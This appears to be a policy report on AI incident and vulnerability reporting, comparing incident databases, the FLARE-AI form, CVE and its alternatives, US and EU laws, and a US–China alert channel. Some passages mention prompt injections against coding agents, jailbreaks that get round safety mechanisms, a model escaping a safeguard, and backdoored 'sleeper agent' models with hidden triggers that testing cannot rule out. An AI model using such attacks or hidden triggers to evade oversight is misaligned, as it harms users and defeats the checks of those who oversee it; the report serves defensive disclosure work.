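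| Permissions | Shows which installations are at risk | Helps explain how far the damage spread |
| Connected tools | Shows which other suppliers may need to change something | Shows which companies may have logs of the event |
| Success rate | Shows how reliable an attack is | Often unavailable, because the event happened once |
| Reproduction | Shows who has repeated the attack, and who else could | Shows who has confirmed the event, and how |

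A record should include the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If an attack works in three of 60 attempts, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. The record should also show whether the vendor still offers the model, since outsiders can't repeat a test on a hosted model that the vendor has withdrawn.

### Who runs the databases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because AI had nothing like aviation's records of past accidents. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. According to Our World in Data (2026), anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it using public sources.

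The newest incident in the AI Incident Database in mid-November was number 1828. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July, and the editors had issued about 210 more by mid-November. The database's staff page names only two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, nearly ten times as many as the next named contributor. This probably makes the entries more consistent, but the database also depends heavily on Atherton staying.

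The database is also short of money. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the American nonprofit UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including engineers. But in November 2025 visitors downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and hosting costs jumped the next month. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) therefore sought sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services, offering early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies profit when customers worry about AI, so the database should make its sponsors' requests public. Still, sponsorship makes the database less likely to become dependent on a government.

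The OECD, whose members include the United States but not China, runs a much larger and more automated collection. Software for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*) gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and writes the summaries and labels. The monitor had about 19,027 entries in mid-November. It had about 17,048 two months earlier, according to an entry page, OECD (2025), so it grew by about 34 a day.

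The OECD's total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, but it is a better measure of how much journalists write about AI than of how much harm AI does. It includes hazards, defined as events that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent examples are a US Federal Reserve report that ranked AI as a financial risk and an Indian contract for spy satellites. The OECD's monitor also labelled a Microsoft outage an AI incident, even though its own explanation included the company's denial that AI had caused the failure.

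The monitor's entry on the hidden marker in Claude Code shows a more basic problem. The summary correctly describes code that detected users in China, but the explanation for the label "AI incident" describes a boss who used AI projections at work and an employee whose mental health suffered. The OECD software seems to have mixed up two stories. The explanation justifies the label by citing harm that had already happened to the employee. Nobody had shown comparable harm from the marker, so a correct explanation might have led to a different label.

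Readers can spot this mistake only because the OECD, to its credit, publishes the software's reasoning. One bad entry isn't enough to estimate how common such errors are. If someone checked 400 randomly chosen entries and found mistakes in about 10%, the true rate would probably be within three percentage points of that. At 30 minutes per entry, three full-time editors could check every new entry, which seems affordable for an organisation with 38 member governments.

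MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful use of automation. The tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and its staff compared eight models with two expert reviewers in a pilot study.

Two other collections focus on technical problems. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which publishes user-submitted cases and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. MITRE, which also operates the CVE Program, collects reports of attacks on AI systems. Its reporting form has 53 fields, 15 of them required. According to Longpre and colleagues, MITRE shares these reports with other organisations but has no process for publishing them. An ordinary user therefore can't use them to check a government's warning.

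### FLARE-AI

Before designing FLARE-AI, the public form that can send reports to CERT/CC, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for little more than the model's name, although developers told the researchers they also need its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter reached the model. That last detail matters because Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website than inside another company's product. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently it needs a response.

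A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions. One is about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. A "yes" to that question stops the report and directs the reporter to specialist authorities. The other two determine the type of report.

| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No obvious malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has already happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
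| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

Rehberger's DNS flaw would count as a vulnerability, and an agent deleting somebody's folder by mistake would count as a real-world incident. Claude Code's hidden marker is harder to classify. A reporter who thinks secret tracking harms people's rights would call it an incident, while one who doesn't might call it a hazard. Maintainers of databases that count these reports should expect some such disagreement.

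The reporter then sees only the questions that fit that type. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30. By default the service doesn't store the report. The reporter can just download it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers, then sends the report by email or directly into their systems, in a machine-readable format.

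This lets someone with a prompt injection that works on three companies' agents fill out one form instead of three. But every extra recipient makes an embargo harder to keep. If each of five recipients has a 2% chance of leaking a report, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one will. Governments may also learn of the flaw, because a report to Alibaba about its own model would trigger China's two-day rule.

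Between June and August 2025, the designers of the reporting form consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. The designers then fixed the problems these testers encountered, which included confusing terms, questions with no "unknown" option and file uploads with no space to explain the file. They also replaced "real-world incident" in the opening question with plainer wording about whether harm had already occurred.

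That is good evidence that the form is easier to use than its first draft. It does not show that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, better reports or faster fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. A study could ask researchers to report the same flaws through FLARE-AI and through vendors' own forms, then compare how long reporting took and how often recipients could reproduce the flaws. Independent researchers should probably run it, because FLARE-AI's developers include the founder of the AI Incident Database and staff from Google and CERT/CC's parent institute.

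The paper's sample report also suggests that reporters will make mistakes. It describes a test that extracted part of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but lists the affected version as GPT-3.5-Turbo and says the flaw has already caused real-world harm. A careful recipient would have to ask the reporter about both points. The paper covers many kinds of information, but none is specifically about an agent's permissions. The closest are the other software involved and the access an attacker needs. A reporter could describe the permissions in the free text, but software couldn't reliably compare them across reports.

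No Chinese company took part in the consultation, and the researchers acknowledge that it focused on North America and Europe. But FLARE-AI is open source, so a Chinese university could adapt the form and add its own recipients.

### Disclosure centres that use tags

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends coordination centres that would send out reports by subscription, an idea from earlier work by Longpre and others. Each report would carry tags, so Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model, while a government agency could subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". The centres would also use standard forms, and testers who followed the rules would get legal protection.

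FLARE-AI lets the reporter decide who receives a report, whereas a tag-based centre has recipients sign up in advance. A small company that had built a product on Llama and signed up would hear about a flaw in the model even if the reporter didn't know about the product, provided that somebody had tagged the report correctly.

But subscriptions would be risky for unpatched flaws, because an intelligence service could follow the cybersecurity tag and receive a steady supply of them. Majumdar and colleagues don't explain who would run the centres or approve subscribers, and these are the hardest questions when governments are rivals. Admitting only American agencies would give Washington an advantage, while admitting every government would help all of their hackers. A centre could avoid much of this problem by sending unpatched flaws only to the affected developers and sharing them with other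 subscribers after a fix.

### Laws on incident reporting

Companies have the best information about their own AI incidents but rarely share it. McGregor blames liability, because lawyers suing a company can demand its written account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That may make products safer, but it won't help outsiders compare them. Laws that require companies to report incidents could overcome their reluctance.

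The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A coding agent usually isn't high-risk, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires notices about exploited vulnerabilities.

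California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists loss of control, unauthorised tampering and deliberate evasion of safeguards among the incidents covered. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the California Legislature. The office may accept reports made under a federal system instead, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

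The reports are not public. California's public records law doesn't apply to them, but officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The public may learn something from an annual report to the governor and legislature, which combines the incidents and removes names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

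Members of Congress have proposed several federal systems:

- **H.R. 9333** would set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws under NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) calls for a national database of flaws. For incidents, it tells NIST to work with industry, researchers and others on common definitions, reporting guidelines and norms for disclosure, and to assess whether tracking incidents is worth the cost. It doesn't order NIST to start collecting them.
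- **Senator Mark Warner's bill**, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have NIST collect voluntary incident reports, give each incident one identifier and open a public database.
- **Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill**, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make reporting compulsory for selected developers. They would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the bill's referral to a House committee on 25 June 2026 as its latest step.

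The systems differ in who sees the reports.

| Law or bill | Who receives reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | No routine publication of individual reports |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them | An anonymised annual summary |
| H.R. 9333 | NIST, or a research institution it chooses | Depends on rules that NIST has yet to develop |
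| Warner's bill | NIST | A database |
| Moran's bill | The Commerce Department, which must tell Congress about the gravest threats within 48 hours | Nothing from the reports, which the bill protects from disclosure |

Under SB 53 and Moran's bill, a government would know about dangerous behaviour in an agent that people elsewhere are still using. Critics object to China's vulnerability rules for the same reason. The parallel isn't exact, because many AI incidents are of no use to a hacker. But if a company reports that its model escaped a safeguard, the report may describe a method that still works, and the published summaries of SB 53 don't mention any rule restricting such reports to agencies that only do defence.

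Warner's bill may worry foreign users more, because it would also require developers to give the NSA their most advanced models at least 21 days before release. That includes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The NSA could use this time to find flaws that need fixing or that it wants to exploit. A Chinese or Brazilian ministry could reasonably hesitate to rely on the incident database, even if it is entirely fair.

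Other proposals would share information more privately. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Members of such centres, usually companies, warn each other about threats without telling the public. A draft Pentagon programme would collect AI incidents and vulnerabilities from contractors, though Mondaq warns that it may give those who report problems less protection than they hope for.

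### Extending CVE or building a separate system

An earlier U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have required NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. H.R. 9333 lets NIST choose between changing an existing database and creating a new one.

The best reason to extend CVE is that administrators and scanning software already use it. It also covers agents better than some accounts suggest, with records for EchoLeak and several flaws in Claude Code. Longpre and colleagues write that the list has only two records related to machine learning. That count can't include flaws in AI applications like these, though it may be roughly right for flaws in the models themselves.

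CVE's weakness is that its rules exclude most jailbreaks and anything without a security impact. H.R. 9333 would cover any behaviour that breaks a system's safety or security policy, even if nobody meant harm. Warner's bill would also cover many jailbreaks, because it defines a vulnerability to include attacks that "circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of an AI system. If NIST used that definition while the CVE Program kept its own, the same jailbreak would count as a vulnerability in one American database but not in another.

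A separate system would also duplicate work. The DNS flaw in Claude Code already has CVE and GitHub identifiers, and a new AI database would add a third. Staff would have to keep the severity, affected versions and fixes consistent across all three. NIST and CISA duplicated thousands of records even when they were working on the same list.

Extending CVE would probably cost less at first than building a new database, but the people doing the work are already overloaded, and testing an intermittent prompt injection takes longer than copying a version number. H.R. 9333 authorises no money for either option. Without funding, a new database could depend on a few dedicated people and face a large hosting bill, as the AI Incident Database does.

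Neither option would remove the system from American control. NIST could hand the database in H.R. 9333 to a university or research institution, but only one that meets definitions in American law. What the database publishes may matter more than who hosts it. If every record is public and anyone can copy the whole collection, other countries can notice changes and keep the database running if the United States stops paying, which they couldn't do with a confidential collection.

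A sensible compromise would keep security flaws in CVE, with optional fields for the model, the agent's permissions and the attack's success rate. A separate database could hold incidents and harmful behaviour, and cite the CVE identifier when a known vulnerability was involved. Some prompt injections would not clearly belong in either database, so the operators of both should accept reports that are hard to classify and transfer them later if necessary, instead of turning the reporter away.

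McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because companies and politicians already accept that governments collect security data, while collecting evidence of harm invites disputes over liability. This is probably the quickest way to get a government system running. But Piao and colleagues found that most publicly reported AI incidents involved harmful content, so a security-first system would miss most of them. The AI Incident Database, which has two editors, would have to keep recording them.

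## Ways to reduce dependence on any one government

The CVE list could stop if the United States ended its funding, and almost nobody outside the Chinese government can check what happens to a report after it reaches NVDB. Other institutions can reduce such risks by maintaining parallel lists, publishing evidence that anyone can test, or keeping channels open between rivals. The table shows how each design affects performance on the six tests of trustworthiness.

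| Design | Tests it helps | Tests it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| European vulnerability database | Continuity | Accuracy, if its entries drift away from the CVE records they copy |
| GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme | Continuity, speed, equal treatment | Accuracy and secrecy |
| Advisories with repeatable tests | Accuracy, checkability | Secrecy, if the test comes out before the patch |
| Logs that expose later changes | Checkability | None, if the log leaves out details of unpatched flaws |
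| Published client code | Checkability | Secrecy, because attackers can read it too |
| Contact between CERTs | Speed, secrecy | Checkability, because outsiders can't see the messages |
| US–China incident channel | Speed | Equal treatment, because other countries have no access |

### The European database

ENISA's European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) gives each entry its own number and matches it to a CVE identifier. A 2022 EU directive required the database, although a summary on daily.dev lists it among the backups that the 2025 funding scare prompted.

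*The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) examined 1,510 entries for exploited vulnerabilities and 1,291 for vulnerabilities that European authorities had coordinated. All 2,801 had CVE identifiers. The entries for exploited vulnerabilities had largely come from other databases, and SecurityWeek names CISA's catalogue and the CVE Program among the European database's sources.

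ENISA had coordinated only about 2.1% of the vulnerabilities. Spain's INCIBE had assigned more than all the other European public authorities combined. The only other national teams taking part were from Poland, Finland and Slovakia. The European contribution was growing quickly, but it depended heavily on INCIBE.

If the CVE website went offline, administrators could still look up older flaws in the EUVD, and ENISA could keep numbering new ones in its own series. Manufacturers could also keep reporting exploited vulnerabilities to EU authorities, because the form doesn't require a CVE or EUVD identifier, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. But ENISA would find it much harder to replace the hundreds of organisations that write CVE records.

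The database helps less with equal treatment, because EU governments have their own AI companies to promote and also regulate American and Chinese ones. But a US agency that wanted to keep a flaw in an American AI agent secret would now risk a European team publishing it.

### GCVE and its independent issuers

GCVE, the Global CVE initiative, is a more radical alternative. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, announced it on 16 April 2025, the day the contract for the CVE list was due to expire. *GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) describes how it works. Dulaunoy works at CIRCL and on GCVE, so the paper is reliable on the design but is not an independent assessment.

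Each organisation that issues GCVE identifiers has its own number, which appears in every identifier it assigns. The number 0 stands for the CVE Program, so CVE-2026-4039 becomes GCVE-0-2026-4039, and software can convert one into the other. Two issuers can't use the same identifier by accident, but they can easily give different identifiers to the same flaw.

In GCVE, issuers publish vulnerability records on their own servers without asking anyone's permission. CIRCL keeps a signed directory of the issuers and the addresses of their records, and users download from the issuers they trust. The directory includes Red Hat, Ericsson, Slovakia's national response team and the EUVD.

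This arrangement would make one kind of abuse much less effective. If MITRE quietly ignored a researcher's request for a CVE identifier, the researcher could go to any willing GCVE issuer or apply to become one.

Issuers can also publish corrections and objections. For example, NVDB could publish a record calling Claude Code's hidden marker a backdoor, and Anthropic could publish a linked record disputing that term. Organisations can likewise disagree about whether attackers are using a flaw, with each stating its evidence and confidence, so users don't have to rely on CISA's catalogue alone.

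This freedom weakens protection against bad records and early disclosure. GCVE requires issuers to declare how they operate but does not evaluate their approach to disclosure. One issuer may publish attack details as soon as it assigns an identifier, while another may share records only within a closed group. An intelligence service could run either kind of issuer and comply with the rules.

Dulaunoy accepts that some issuers may publish misleading or malicious records, and expects users to choose whom to trust. A large bank has staff who can do that, but a programmer in Jakarta would probably get whichever issuers the maker of a scanning tool had selected. Much of the power would therefore move from governments to toolmakers.

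GCVE also still relies on a central body, CIRCL, which controls issuer numbers. A 2025 presentation by GCVE compares its role to that of IANA, which hands out blocks of internet addresses. The US government supervised IANA until 2016, despite years of objections from other governments. According to VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System*, CIRCL and the EU fund GCVE. However, anyone can copy the directory, so a group that disagreed with CIRCL could set up a rival one fairly cheaply.

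### One OpenClaw flaw with several identifiers

Parallel lists can split an ordinary vulnerability record into separate entries, as happened with the flaw in how OpenClaw copied settings from its skills. GCVE's database brings those entries together.

| Source | Identifier | Versions it lists as affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB, in the CVE list | CVE-2026-4039 | 2026.2.19-2 | 6.3 |
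| NVD | CVE-2026-4039 | All before 2026.2.21 | 8.8 |
| OpenClaw project, on GitHub | GHSA-82g8-464f-2mv7 | All before 2026.2.21 | Moderate |
| CNVD | CNVD-2026-14391 | 2026.2.19-2 | Medium |

VulDB turns its own entry numbers into GCVE identifiers by adding a prefix, so the flaw can also be GCVE-100-350651.

The disagreement about versions could do more harm than the gap between the scores. Suppose a user still runs OpenClaw from early February. A tool that relies on the version listed by VulDB or CNVD may report this copy as safe, while one that uses GitHub's range will report that it needs an update. The project's developers probably know best which versions are affected, since they wrote the faulty code.

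GitHub's database also added a second advisory for the flaw on 12 March, 28 minutes after VulDB published the CVE record, and withdrew it as a duplicate five hours later. The withdrawn page stays online so that old links still work.

Software could match these entries because GitHub and CNVD both include the CVE identifier. The Chinese database therefore also relies on the American-funded list to connect its entry to the others. But all of the entries link to the same change in OpenClaw's public source code, and that change has a hash computed from its contents. Any database could use this hash to match records, and no government has to assign it.

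Matching records by their fix would not work for a flaw on a vendor's servers, where there is no public change to link to. Prompt injections would be the hardest to match, because their wording varies widely. Wrongly merging two flaws is more dangerous than listing one flaw twice, because an administrator who has fixed the first will assume the second is gone too. Dulaunoy lists better guidance on duplicates and conflicting records as future work.

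### Tests that rivals can repeat

More lists don't help much if they all repeat the same unsupported claim. An advisory is easier to trust if it includes a test that readers can run themselves. For an ordinary bug, the comparison Syed and Khan proposed would be a sufficient test.

A test for prompt injection needs many attempts. If an attack still works 1% of the time after a fix, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing it fail 299 times in a row. An advisory that declares such an attack fixed should therefore report around 300 attempts. The issuer can withhold the attack text until users have the patch.

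Laboratories in several countries could repeat the test. Confirmation from the vendor's country would be stronger evidence than confirmation from the accusing country, because a laboratory there is less likely to confirm a false accusation. As an invented example, suppose any laboratory confirms 80% of true accusations, but one in the accusing country also confirms 30% of false ones, while one in the vendor's country confirms only 2%. Confirmation from the accusing country then multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by less than three, and confirmation from the vendor's country multiplies them by 40. For the same reason, an American laboratory that confirmed NVDB's findings about Claude Code would persuade more people than a second Chinese one.

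A laboratory in Beijing can't test Claude without breaking Anthropic's terms, and an American agency may hesitate to open an account with a Chinese company. Vendors could solve this access problem by giving test accounts to laboratories in countries such as Singapore or Brazil, with every vendor setting the same conditions.

### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

A digital signature shows who published a record and whether anyone else has altered it, but it doesn't stop the publisher from changing a date and signing the new version. GCVE's signature protects only the directory of issuers, so that an attacker can't redirect users to false records.

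To expose changes by the publisher, a database can keep a chained log. Each day the operator computes a hash, the kind of code that Anthropic publishes on its dashboard:

Today's hash = H(today's new and changed records + yesterday's hash)

The operator then publishes the result. If someone later alters an old date in the log, every hash from that day onwards changes, and anyone who saved one of the original hashes can see that it no longer matches. If CNNVD had kept such a log in 2017, its operators could still have delayed entries, but they couldn't have changed 267 dates without leaving evidence. Rival governments would be well suited to keeping copies of each other's hashes, since each has a motive to expose tampering by the other.

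The same method could reveal how long a government knew about a flaw before the public did. NVDB or Gold Eagle could publish a hash of each report on the day it arrives and release the report after the patch. The agency would add a long random number before computing the hash, so that nobody could guess the contents by hashing likely descriptions. It would also give the reporter a receipt. If the agency left an especially useful flaw out of the log, the reporter could prove it, although a company in China might not dare to.

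### Client code, and what stays out of sight

Publishing the source code of an agent's client program lets outsiders see what it does on their machines. But they also need to know that the vendor ships the program they have read, which British examiners had trouble confirming with Huawei. A reproducible build solves this problem by letting anyone compile the published code and get a file identical to the vendor's.

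A vendor could still send a safe future update to most customers and a malicious one to a single ministry. To prevent this, the vendor could list the hash of every release in a public log, and the agent could refuse any update whose hash is not in the log. The vendor could still publish a harmful update, but it couldn't hide it by sending it to only a few customers. This would partly address the fear that led the United States to ban Kaspersky.

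Published code would have revealed Claude Code's list of Chinese gateways on the first day. Anthropic would then probably have done its checks on its own servers, where researchers can't inspect them. Users would still have been better off, because a server can only examine what the client sends.

Outsiders can't verify much about a hosted agent. They can repeat an attack to see whether it still works, but they can't tell whether someone used it last month, whether the vendor kept the stolen data, or whether customers in another country get a different model. Some chips can sign a statement saying which software they are running. That would help, but the leading makers of these chips are American, so a Chinese user would have to trust another American company.

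Anyone can download an open model and test the same file as everyone else. But the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a model can behave well until its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were ten random lowercase letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than four years. Researchers may find a hidden trigger by examining the model's internal workings, but they can't yet rule one out. Shared testing of models can therefore confirm an accusation against a vendor much more easily than it can clear the vendor.

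### CERTs, FIRST and the UN norm

CERTs often work together even when their governments don't. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea signed a memorandum on handling incidents in 2011 and have met regularly since, through several disputes between the countries. Such contacts work partly because the messages are routine. For example, one team tells another that certain machines are sending out malware, and the second team contacts the owners.

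FIRST maintains a set of colour labels for this kind of exchange. A red label restricts a message to its named recipients, while a clear label, formerly white, allows anyone to publish it. Germany's cybersecurity agency marked its advisory on the OpenClaw flaws "white". The labels work well among teams that want to keep cooperating, but they have no legal force, so a team that receives a red message may still have to show it to its own government.

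In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under these norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. They should not attack each other's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

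The reporting norm sets no deadline and doesn't forbid a state from exploiting a vulnerability before reporting it. China could say that its two-day rule encourages reporting, the United States could point to its equities process, and neither would obviously be wrong. Governments could make the norm more useful by agreeing to publish how many vulnerabilities they withheld each year and for how long, which they could do without revealing any particular flaw.

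### Exemptions from sanctions

The American authorisation for vulnerability disclosure to Huawei was a good idea, but it left FIRST unsure whether general discussions of new attacks were legal. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, made a broader exception. It exempted information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure and incident response from its controls on hacking technology. However, China is not a member. The exemption also doesn't lift sanctions on a named company, so it would not have settled FIRST's question.

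A more useful exemption would apply automatically whenever a government sanctions a technology company. It would cover reports about the company's products, flaws in components it uses, samples of malware, and attack techniques that may work on many agents. It should apply to group discussions as well as private reports.

Such an exemption would help a sanctioned company's customers get patches, and governments would have to do little because it would permit sharing without requiring it. The main risk is that the company might pass early information to its government's hackers. A sender could reduce this risk by giving the company enough detail to block an attack, as Microsoft does with its Chinese partners, and withholding a working example of the attack until the patch is out.

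### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover US controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

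*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from the White House and China's State Council, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the State Council wrote "AI". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). If the two governments can't agree on what to call the technology, they may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

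A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), described the channel as still only a concept and said the main dispute was over who decides that a threat is serious. It also recounted a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026 because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear parts bound for Iran. CNN published the story two days before Bessent's proposal. Neither government has linked the two, but the case suggests that the channel could be more about military mistakes than software flaws.

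On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

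The two governments could use the channel for agent flaws if they wanted to. Suppose criminals used a flaw in a Chinese coding agent to break into American hospitals. China's industry ministry would know about the flaw within two days of the vendor learning of it, and could tell Washington which versions to block before a patch was ready. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes experts who saw room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses despite the mistrust. But a warning sent only to Washington would not help a hospital in Jakarta, so each government would also need to pass warnings on to other countries' CERTs.

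### Would governments give up an advantage?

The most serious objection to these designs is that governments will not give up useful early knowledge of flaws. An agency that can read a rival ministry's files through an unpatched agent has little reason to log the flaw, let alone report it through a hotline. A government will probably accept the parts of any agreement that don't require it to give up an advantage.

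Many of these designs can work even if intelligence agencies keep the flaws they know about secret. Parallel lists and repeatable tests mostly concern flaws that are already public or nearly so, and independent researchers can run the tests without a government's consent. A chained log requires an agency's cooperation, but refusing to keep one gives users a reason to trust the agency less.

AI may also reduce the value of keeping a flaw secret. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else will find it, the chance within a year is 72%. A government whose own banks and hospitals use the same agent then has more reason to get the flaw fixed. But an intelligence agency could make the same calculation and decide to exploit the flaw sooner.

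### One failure or many partial lists

A second objection is that several lists may burden defenders more than one list that occasionally fails. Each additional list adds duplicates and conflicting versions that defenders must sort out, and small organisations have no staff for this.

A second vulnerability list could conflict with the CVE list, but it could also serve as a backup if the CVE list stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that the second list conflicts with 5% of CVE records, that it could fully replace the CVE list, and that a conflict causes as much trouble as a missing record. At the 2026 rate of about 95,000 CVE records a year, the second list would create about 4,750 conflicts a year. In a 30-day CVE stoppage, it would keep about 7,800 flaws from going without a shared record.

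| | 30-day failure | Six-month failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws without a shared record | 7,800 | 47,500 |
| Yearly chance of failure at which a second list pays off | 61% | 10% |
| The same, if software resolves nine conflicts in ten | 6% | 1% |

On these figures, a second list that leaves everyone to resolve conflicts by hand is worthwhile only if long failures are fairly likely, while one that resolves most conflicts automatically is worthwhile even if they are unlikely. The likelihood of failure needed to justify either list may be lower than these figures suggest, because a missing record is probably worse than a conflict, which leaves the administrator with at least one warning.

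The chance of the CVE programme failing is hard to estimate. According to the summary on daily.dev, CISA and MITRE reportedly moved its funding to a protected part of the budget, which makes another accidental lapse less likely. That change would not stop an administration that wanted to use the list as leverage. Some companies have reserved blocks of CVE identifiers in case the programme stops, but at the 2026 rate a block of 1,000 would meet worldwide demand for only about four days.

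The calculation also depends on the backup being able to work alone, which nobody has shown. ENISA and CIRCL could test this by running a copy of each database for a week without data from CVE, NVD or CISA, then counting how many of that week's new flaws it listed. The first count might be very low, since every European entry that Ruohonen examined had a CVE identifier, but the test would reveal the problem before a real failure.
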